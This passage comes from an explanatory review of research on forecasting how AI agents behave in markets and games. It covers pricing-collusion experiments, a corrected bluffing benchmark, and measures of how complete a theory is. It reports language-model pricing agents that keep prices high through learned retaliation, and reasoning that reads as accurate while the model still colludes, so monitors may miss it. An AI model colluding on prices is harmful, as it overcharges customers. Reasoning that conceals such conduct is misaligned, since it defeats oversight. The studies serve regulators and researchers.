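Tran and Yu used the audit to study what small language models learn from reinforcement learning. Their main model, Qwen3-0.6B, initially charged far more than a monopolist would and earned 13 percent of the Nash profit. They trained separate versions of it against three kinds of rival: a copy of itself, a program that copied the model's last price, and a program that often undercut it. Then they paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each kind.

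| Trained against | Price | Profit compared with Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Cost plus 0.5 | 1.05 times | 0 | Loses 0.08 |
| A copying rival | Twice its cost | 1.50 times | 0 | Gains 0.39 |
| A cheating rival | Twice its cost | 1.49 times | 1 | Loses 0.18 |

(The last column is in units of one period's Nash profit. Its first figure comes from the profit formula above, with the rival's price unchanged.)

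Self-play taught the model a fixed markup. Its copy never undercut it systematically, so nothing in training rewarded a response to the rival's price.

The model learned to keep its price high against the copying rival, because the rival matched any cut. But this rival never cut first, so the model never learned how to respond to a cut. When two such models meet, each behaves as if the other would retaliate, although neither would. Tran and Yu call these agents "deterred". By the formula above, a seller that cuts from 2.00 to 1.80 earns 42.1 instead of 33.3 in that period and faces no retaliation afterwards.

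The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of the periods. Only a costly price war would have stopped it. The model instead learned to match the cuts, which amounts to tit-for-tat. Two of these models can enforce high prices, although no one trained either to do so.

The two pairs charge the same price and earn practically the same profits. A regression of one firm's price on its rival's, like the one Fish and colleagues used, can't distinguish them either, because their prices hardly ever change.

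Enforcement was unreliable and weak. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheating rival nine times. Seven of the nine pairs kept prices well above Nash, but a 10 percent cut lost money in only four of them. In the other two runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. With only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. Even an enforcing pair doesn't deter small cuts, because its price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price. If both firms drop to 1.90, each earns 33.7 instead of 33.3.

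The models almost never tried the price war that would have deterred the cheating rival. In each run, they had about 40,000 chances to respond to a price cut and tried a war 5 to 23 times. This form of training reinforces the best of a group of attempts, so it can't reinforce a move that none of them includes. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

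When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one of every ten responses to a price cut, all four models in the experiment learned to respond that way. Three of them did so only in situations like those they had practised in, and only one pair enforced a high price. A model's ability to punish price cuts in one situation is therefore poor evidence of whether it will punish them in another.

The same learning rule can also produce collusion in one market and a habit in another. Tran and Yu had Q-learners trade an asset whose value they knew. Large orders moved the price against the trader, so a cartel would trade less. The Q-learners went 86 percent of the way from the Nash outcome to the cartel outcome. But when one of them traded more, the other didn't react, and the one that deviated earned more by doing so. The Q-learners had given up aggressive trading because random orders from other traders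 had made it look worse than it was.

### What models do without training

Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu only prompted, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, matching a 10 percent cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the Nash level. The same model earned higher profits in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which lasted 300 periods. Tran and Yu stopped after 100, when prices in two sessions were still falling, so we can't tell from either study how often GPT-5.2 colludes.

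For most of the other models, the currency check suggested habits. A tenfold change of unit shifted the relative price level in six of seven cases under Tran and Yu's own prompt. They also found that a model told to consider only the current period still changed its price by about 0.21 units for each unit change in its rival's past price. That is twice the figure that Fish and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with their first prompt, so a positive response to a rival's past prices is weak evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4 itself, and its strategy in the original experiment remains uncertain.

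Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't settle whether their high prices are an equilibrium or a habit. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote with how their prices moved. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning was the most accurate about which firms influenced which, yet the model still priced above the Nash price. A regulator could read an accurate explanation and find no sign of collusion.

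### Markets with different agents

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, while real competitors may use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested one difference between agents at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek's R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
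| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three, four or five patient agents | 36%, 11%, 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers usually weaken collusion, except when the sellers differ in model size. In that case, the larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed.

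*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), however, found that markets with a mix of models were not, on average, significantly less collusive than markets where all sellers ran the same one. Each market had four sellers, and each seller ran the cheapest current model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. In single-model markets, the profit gain was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level. Adding Gemini to a mix raised profits above what these results would suggest, and adding Claude lowered them below that level. The only mixed market significantly less collusive than the average single-model market was the one with all four models.

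Keppo and colleagues gave sellers different goals, information or learning methods, while Lee gave the same goal and information to models from different developers. Sellers with similar goals may be able to coordinate even if different developers built them. But this doesn't explain why four identical agents priced only 11 percent above the competitive level in one study and captured most of the monopoly gain in the other. The number of sellers therefore predicts prices poorly unless the forecaster also knows which model they use.

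Lee's mixed markets also show that high prices can survive with little punishment. Gemini set the highest prices, and the other agents charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. It earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in the same markets.

How a firm connects a model to its market can also affect prices. Bichler and colleagues found that pairs of agents kept prices high when they chose a price every period from the full history, including the rival's prices. Pairs moved towards the Nash equilibrium when each agent received a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 periods, chose probabilities for a range of prices.

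Mixing the two approaches could produce a cycle. One agent set a very high price, the other learned to undercut it, and the first occasionally dropped its price to win back customers before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues conclude that forecasters should study such moving patterns instead of looking only for a stable equilibrium. An average price would describe this market badly, because it might be one that neither agent ever charges.

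### The same prices, different forecasts

Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at prices, because high prices hurt customers whatever the cause. Prices are a reasonable measure of harm, but they aren't enough to predict what will happen when the market changes.

Suppose both firms charge 2.00 and a newcomer takes over one of them. If the remaining firm always charges twice its cost, the newcomer's best price is about 1.69, which earns it 43.7 instead of 33.3 and gives customers a cheaper option. If the remaining firm copies its rival's last price, a lasting cut to 1.80 earns the newcomer 32.7 per period after the first, less than the 33.3 it would earn at 2.00, so it has little reason to cut. A forecaster who had seen only the old prices couldn't have known whether to expect a price cut.

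The effect of a rule that hides rivals' prices depends on why prices are high. If firms keep prices high by threatening to match any cut, the rule would remove that threat because they could no longer detect a cut. It would not affect a seller that already ignores its rival. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, restricting one seller's access to its rival's past prices reduced the price rise from 22 to 7 percent, so those agents were probably not following fixed markups.

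Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three interventions on DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' market. Without intervention, its prices were lower than GPT-4's, but 76 percent of runs with the first prompt still ended above the Nash level. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to the Nash level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the Nash level for that market.

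These reactions rule out a fixed markup for Garra's agents, but the agents could be either copying their rivals or following recent profits. If a newcomer kept its price high, agents that copy would raise their prices to match, while agents that follow profits might discover that undercutting it is profitable.

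## What data would validate a prediction

The pricing experiments show that researchers must design a test carefully to learn why agents behave as they do. But even a well-designed test fails if the recorded choices aren't the agents' own. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found this problem when they checked their own benchmark of 1,855 games among seven language models. Their correction lists each error and is a good guide to what a reliable test needs.

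### A benchmark and its correction

In their bluffing game, each of two players privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and then claims a number, which must be at least as high as the real one. Each player also chooses a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and if the claims tie, each player earns 1. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points to the other player.

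The first release reported that bluffing had settled within 4 percent of the equilibrium rate. Two unrelated errors produced this match.

One was a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. Models that reason at length often used up the limit before answering and returned nothing. The software then filled in a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5, and recorded them as the model's choice. This happened in 1,274 of 1,280 replies from Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 1,101 of 1,280 from GPT-5 Mini. A claim of 1 is never a bluff, so these invented moves lowered the measured bluffing rate. In the last two rounds, players with a number of 3 or below appeared to bluff 34.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 51.5 percent when empty replies were excluded.

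The other error was in the target. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived a rate of 0.340 from payoffs that differed from those in the software. For the game that the models actually played, they have since found this equilibrium:

1. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability.
2. A player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability.
3. A player with a 3 or more tells the truth.

Players with a 3 or below therefore bluff two-thirds of the time on average. We can check this by hand. A player has a 6 and claims 6 with probability 1/6, and has a 1 and claims 6 with probability 1/12, so one in three claims of 6 is a bluff. Challenging it earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, which leaves the other player indifferent, as a mixed equilibrium requires. Claims of 3, 4 and 5 give the same result.

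A similar check would have exposed the original target. If both players had followed the strategies behind it, either could have gained about 1.05 points per round by switching, which is a lot in a game worth about 1.4 points per round. (Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that the new equilibrium is the only one, so 2/3 may not be the only rate that theory allows.)

The empty replies also distorted the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded each one as a defection, and they made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. Defecting scores well against cooperative opponents, and the first release described Kimi's play as strategic timing. In an auction, the software replaced unusable replies with a bid of half the item's value. That is the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to play perfectly.

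Models that answered properly got misleading scores too, because some of their opponents hadn't answered. The first release reported that models good at bluffing were bad at predicting a partner's confidence, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had enough valid replies in both games to test this. For those four, the correlation was −0.98 when the ratings included invalid games and −0.36 when they didn't. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the claim.

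They also reversed a result about framing. The first release showed two models' bluffing rates falling to zero when the prompt described the game in more formal or more minimal language, but only because the analysis program had found no data for those prompts and reported zero. The corrected rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 58 to 59 percent under all three wordings. GPT-4o Mini's rose from 8 percent with the original wording to 67 and 65 percent with the others. The cause of that increase is unclear, because only the original prompt used the word "bluff" and only the reworded ones listed each round's permitted claims.

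### What predicted the corrected data

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then compared forecasts of whether a player whose number was 3 or below would bluff. The table shows the log loss on held-out matches for the five models with usable data.

| Model | Bluff rate | Propensity baseline | Constant 2/3 | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 11% | 0.363 | 1.020 | 0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.605 | 0.899 | 0.693 |
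| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.650 | 0.644 | 0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.608 | 0.611 | 0.680 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.620 | 0.615 | 0.693 |

The propensity baseline did as well as or better than every equilibrium and QRE forecast. The constant forecast of 2/3 had a slightly lower loss for DeepSeek and Claude, but the differences were not statistically meaningful. The constant forecast did well only for models whose rate was close to 2/3.

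The full equilibrium did far worse than any forecast in the table because it also predicts which numbers players bluff with. In equilibrium, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Claude bluffed 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3. Claude's average bluffing rate was near the equilibrium rate, even though its pattern across the numbers was almost the opposite.

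The result for QRE is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because the payoff formula that Pechon-Elkins and Chun give for their QRE estimates is still the one from the first release. In that formula, an unchallenged bluff earns the number claimed plus 2 points. QRE might have done better with the real payoffs.

### What a usable record contains

Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their results because they had kept the models' raw replies. A table of moves alone would have shown Kimi K2 defecting, but not that its reply was empty. Researchers should keep full transcripts and mark each move as valid or invalid, so that anyone can repeat the analysis with and without the invalid moves.

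Removing invalid replies is only a partial solution. If a model reaches its output limit mainly on difficult decisions, the remaining replies overrepresent easy ones. It's better to raise the limit and rerun the decisions that were cut off.

The analyst should compute the equilibrium from the code that awards the points, then check that the prompt describes the same game. The code and the prompt can differ even when both look reasonable. In the benchmark's confidence game, the software sent both players a message saying they had earned a point for a good prediction, but gave the point to only one. A model that responded sensibly to that message could look irrational to an analyst who used the real scores.

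Records also need to include the exact model version. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, tested a single version of GPT-4o Mini but gave its date as July 2024 in some places and August 2024 in others, so a reader who wanted to repeat the experiment wouldn't know which to request. Even a correct version name won't help if the company retires the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun had collected their data, and Google scheduled Gemini 2.0 Flash for shutdown in March 2026. Including some models whose weights anyone can download and store would keep at least part of an experiment repeatable.

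The data should cover several wordings of each game, because an apparently harmless change in wording can have a large effect on the model's choices. When Vidler and Walsh asked a model for a move in rock-paper-scissors, it chose rock 75 percent of the time. When they added the word "randomly" to the request, it chose rock 90 percent of the time, even further from the equilibrium rate of one-third.

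At least some of the games should be absent from the models' training data. Researchers can generate new payoffs, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun did with the conditions of their games, but later models could train on any transcripts that are published. Researchers could publish the transcripts and the program that generates the games, but withhold some of the games it produces for future tests.

Finally, researchers should write down the forecast before they see the data. Otherwise, an analyst of the bluffing game could compare the results with 2/3 (the equilibrium rate for low numbers), 1/3 (the equilibrium rate for all numbers), 0.340 (the old target) or 1/2 (a coin toss), and many results will be close to one of these by chance. A useful forecast states the event it predicts, which rounds count, the rule for excluding replies, how it will be scored and the baseline it has to beat.

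Zhu and colleagues took this approach in a follow-up to their study of human play. They had used the first experiment to build an index of how complex a game is, and they then preregistered a test of it with new participants and 500 new games. The index correlated with how long people took to answer (0.23) and how unsure they felt (0.24). These correlations are modest, but they are more convincing than larger ones from the data used to build the index.

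### How many decisions are enough

When Claude Haiku played the bluffing game against a copy of itself, it bluffed about 59 percent of the time with low numbers. The equilibrium rate is 2/3. To tell whether a gap like this is real, we need enough decisions to rule out chance. If p₀ is the predicted rate and p₁ the true one, the number of independent decisions needed is about

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

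The value 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct forecast at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the gap, if it exists, at 80 percent. With p₀ = 2/3 and p₁ = 0.59, n is about 305.

Claude's rate under each wording came from only 95 to 97 decisions. With 97 independent decisions, the test would distinguish a true rate of 0.59 from the equilibrium rate only about 37 percent of the time. The observed rate is therefore compatible with the equilibrium but only weak evidence for it. An experimenter would need about 340 independent decisions to estimate a rate near 2/3 to within five percentage points.

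Smaller gaps are much more expensive to detect. Telling 0.63 from 2/3 takes about 1,300 independent decisions.

Decisions from the same game usually aren't independent, because a player that bluffs successfully early on may keep bluffing. If each game contains m decisions and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 15 decisions per game and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.4. The experimenter needs about 730 decisions from 49 games, instead of 305 decisions from 21 games. If the correlation were 1, every game would count as a single decision, and the experimenter would need 305 games. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

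Repeated calls to a model also may not be fully independent. Vidler and Walsh were concerned that OpenAI's system might return a stored answer to an identical prompt, so they added a unique identifier to each one-shot prompt and regularly changed their access keys. Even without storage, a model at a temperature of zero may give the same answer every time, in which case 3,000 identical calls provide little more information than one.

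The same reasoning applies to wordings and opponents. Ten thousand decisions under one prompt give a precise rate for that prompt but don't show how much the rate would change under another. Predicting behaviour across prompts requires testing many prompts, even if that means fewer decisions with each.

Rare behaviour needs a different calculation. Suppose an agent never betrays its partner in 3,000 independent trials. If its true betrayal rate were r, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)^3,000. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.001, so the experimenter can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

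If trials show that an agent betrays its partners in at most about 0.1% of decisions, an agent that makes 100,000 such decisions a month could still betray them about 100 times a month. That bound applies only to situations like those in the trials. If the agent betrays partners only when more than $1 million is at stake, trials with $100 at stake would not reveal it, however many were run.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

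Even with plenty of data, a log loss is hard to interpret by itself. A loss of 0.58 may be poor for an agent whose choices follow a simple rule and excellent for one that nearly tosses a coin. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, dealt with this by comparing a theory with the best forecast that the available information allows:

completeness = (error of a naive forecast − error of the theory) / (error of the naive forecast − error of the best possible forecast).

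A theory with a completeness of 0 does no better than the naive forecast, and one with a completeness of 1 does as well as the best possible forecast. A lookup table that gives the usual response to each situation in the data can approximate the best possible forecast, but only if there are many observations of each situation. Zhu and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale is a version of this measure that uses a neural network instead of a lookup table.

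For example, suppose we want to predict Claude's bluffing and know only the player's number, where 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. The lookup table then contains Claude's three bluff rates, one for each number.

| Forecast | Log loss | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0% |
| Equilibrium's average rate (2/3 for every number) | 0.590 | 56% |
| Propensity baseline (73% for every number) | 0.580 | 62% |
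| Lookup table (50%, 82% and 88%) | 0.510 | 100% |

These figures use the same data for fitting and scoring, so they differ from the held-out scores above. By these measures, the propensity baseline beat the theories but still missed more than a third of the variation that the player's number could have predicted. The full equilibrium would have a completeness of zero even with a fitted error rate, because Claude followed it only 48 percent of the time.

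The result depends on what the forecaster knows. Adding the history of the match to the table would probably improve the best possible forecast, which would lower the completeness of the other forecasts. This method suits AI agents unusually well because a researcher can put an agent in the same situation hundreds of times and measure its response directly.

Completeness also depends on which games the researcher picks. Fudenberg and colleagues tested the cognitive hierarchy model on several sets of games that people had played for the first time. Its predictions were wrong 49 percent of the time in one set and 44 percent in another, but completeness was nearly the same (68 and 67 percent) because play in the second set was more predictable. In games where one action was much better than the others against a random opponent, completeness reached 97 percent. An experimenter who used only games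 like these would greatly overestimate how well the model predicts play in general.

A high score can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit anything. The lookup table has a completeness of 100 percent for Claude, but it would for any other agent too. To measure this flexibility, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026) proposed *restrictiveness* in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* as a companion to completeness. The analyst invents many random datasets, fits the theory to each, and divides the theory's average error by the naive forecast's. A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory fits all the invented data perfectly, and 1 means it fits them no better than the naive forecast.

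For the bluffing game, we can invent data by drawing each of the three bluff rates at random between 0 and 1. The lookup table has a restrictiveness of 0. The propensity baseline has a restrictiveness of about 0.7, so it captures about 30 percent of the variation in invented data, compared with 62 percent in Claude's data. This suggests that the baseline's success with Claude reflects a real, general tendency to bluff.

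Fudenberg, Gao and Liang applied both measures to three models of how people play 466 unfamiliar games. A model with one step of reasoning and noisy responses had a completeness of 72.7 percent and a restrictiveness of 0.970, so it predicted well without being able to fit just any data. Adding more steps of reasoning, which required a second parameter, raised completeness only to 72.9 percent. By contrast, a popular three-parameter theory of how people value gambles had a completeness of 95 percent but a restrictiveness of only 0.28, so it would have fitted most plausible data quite well.

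An explanation would also have low restrictiveness if it gave an agent a different level of concern for its partner under every wording and payoff scale. Neural networks trained on an agent's records may have low restrictiveness too. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that machine-learning algorithms generally achieve high completeness because they are flexible.

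A theory with many equilibria can score well simply because it allows many outcomes. Suppose a theory allows either constant cooperation or constant defection, and an agent cooperates 95 percent of the time. The usual measure counts only the prediction that fits best, so the theory scores almost perfectly. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring all the predictions a theory allows, weighted by how likely the theory makes them. If the theory gives the two outcomes equal weight, its average squared error is 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 50 percent cooperation. The worse score is fair because someone using the theory to forecast in advance would not know which outcome to predict.

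### New games, new rivals and new versions

Holding out matches of the same game, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun did, mainly tests whether an agent is consistent. Most forecasters need to know what happens after something changes, so they should hold out data that reflects that change.

| What the test holds out | What it tells a forecaster |
|---|---|
| Games with different payoffs or rules | Whether the forecast survives a new incentive |
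| All matches against certain rivals | Whether it survives a new competitor |
| Every decision by a later version | Whether it survives an update |

Game theory has its best chance of beating a propensity baseline in tests with new games. Suppose the reward for catching a bluff falls from 4 points to 2, while a false accusation still costs 2. The share of bluffs at which a player is indifferent about challenging a claim then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In any equilibrium where players sometimes challenge a claim and sometimes let it pass, the share of bluffs among such claims must also rise to 1/2, whereas the propensity baseline predicts no change. An experimenter could write down both forecasts and run the new game in an afternoon.

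The lookup table of Fudenberg and colleagues can't be used for a game that nobody has played, because it has no entry for that game. They split the decisions in their data at random into fitting and test sets, so the same games appeared in both.

An agent's opponents can affect how it plays even when the game stays the same. With low numbers, Claude bluffed 73 percent of the time in the main experiment, where most of its opponents were other models, but about 59 percent of the time against copies of itself. Chance may explain part of this gap, but a forecaster who had tested Claude only against itself would have predicted too little bluffing. With seven models, an experimenter can hold out each one in turn, but this gives only seven tests of a new rival, even if each test contains thousands of decisions.

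Updates are the hardest change to study because they are rare. Earlier comparisons showed that cooperation can change greatly from one version to the next, but poor records can also make behaviour appear to change when it hasn't. Kimi K2 seemed to bluff very little in the first release, but it returned empty replies and its successor, K2.5, did not, so comparing them would mostly measure whether the models finished their answers. After each update, a forecaster could rerun a small set of standard decisions to check whether the old forecast still holds before relying on it.

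Passing one of these tests doesn't show that a predictor would pass the others. A predictor that learns from a few recent games may stay accurate after a model update, because it can collect new games, but fail when a platform changes its fees. An equilibrium forecast may correctly predict the effect of the fee change but miss a new model's tendency to cooperate.

### Records from deployed agents

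Laboratory data can't establish how agents behave when real customers and money are involved. Establishing this requires records from deployed systems, but most business logs leave out something a forecaster needs.

Rejected offers are the most obvious gap in the data. Suppose one selling agent accepts any offer of at least $40 and another accepts any offer of at least $60. If each has sold only at $60, their sales records could be identical, even if the second has also rejected offers of $50. If demand then falls and every buyer offers $50, the first agent will keep selling and the second will stop. Only a record of rejected offers, or of the agents' instructions, could have revealed the difference beforehand.

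A useful log would contain:

- every offer, counteroffer and rejection, with its time and what the agent knew about its rivals;
- the owner's valuation, such as the lowest price a seller would accept, recorded before bargaining begins;
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and control code, and the temperature;
- a mark on every action that a fallback rule chose because the model had failed to answer.

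Valuations matter because they determine the payoffs. Without them, an analyst can't tell whether an agent that refuses a $50 offer is bargaining badly or rightly keeping an item that its owner values at $55. Analysts can infer valuations from bids, as in the study of Bing advertisers, but they have to assume how bidders behave, so using those valuations to test the same assumption would be partly circular.

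Even complete logs record only what happened. If no rival cut its price, someone would have to force a cut to learn how an agent would react, as in the forced-deviation tests described earlier. A platform could run similar experiments on a small scale by randomly varying fees or the information agents see, and recording each change.

Firms have good reasons not to publish such logs. If buyers learn that a seller will accept $40, they have little reason to offer more. Negotiations may also contain customers' personal information, and prompts and control code may be trade secrets.

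Publishing prices can harm the customers it's meant to help. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, probably because firms could see when a rival had undercut them. Publishing detailed, up-to-date logs of pricing agents could have the same effect.

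No single organisation has all the data a forecaster needs. A marketplace or advertising exchange sees the offers from both sides, but usually not each side's valuations or software. A firm that deploys an agent knows the agent's instructions, but sees only the firm's own negotiations. The model's developer knows which version answered each call, but may not know whether the deal went through, and the developer's contracts may prevent it from studying customers' data.

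Regulators are in the best position to combine these records, because they can require firms to provide them. German law has required petrol stations to report price changes since 2013, which made the study of pricing software there possible. But the stations didn't have to report which software they used, so the researchers had to infer it from the prices. European Union financial rules go further by requiring trading venues to keep records of orders, including cancelled ones, and of the algorithms that generated them. Similar rules for other markets could cover offers and versions, although valuations would still have to come from the owners.

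Researchers may not need to see the logs. A forecaster could submit a prediction program to a marketplace or regulator before a change in fees. After the change, the organisation could run the program on the confidential logs and publish only the log loss of the program and of a propensity baseline. This would fix the forecast in advance without showing rivals any firm's lowest price. The organisation would still have to check that the logs are accurate and that the published scores don't reveal information about individual firms.

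Until such arrangements exist, experiments like Project Deal are a practical compromise. Anthropic knew which model was behind each agent, had the agents' instructions, and could run the same market several times. A future version could ask buyers and sellers in advance how much they value each item, and pay them in a way that rewards honest answers. This would provide the valuations that most commercial logs lack, though it would still be a market among colleagues with small budgets.
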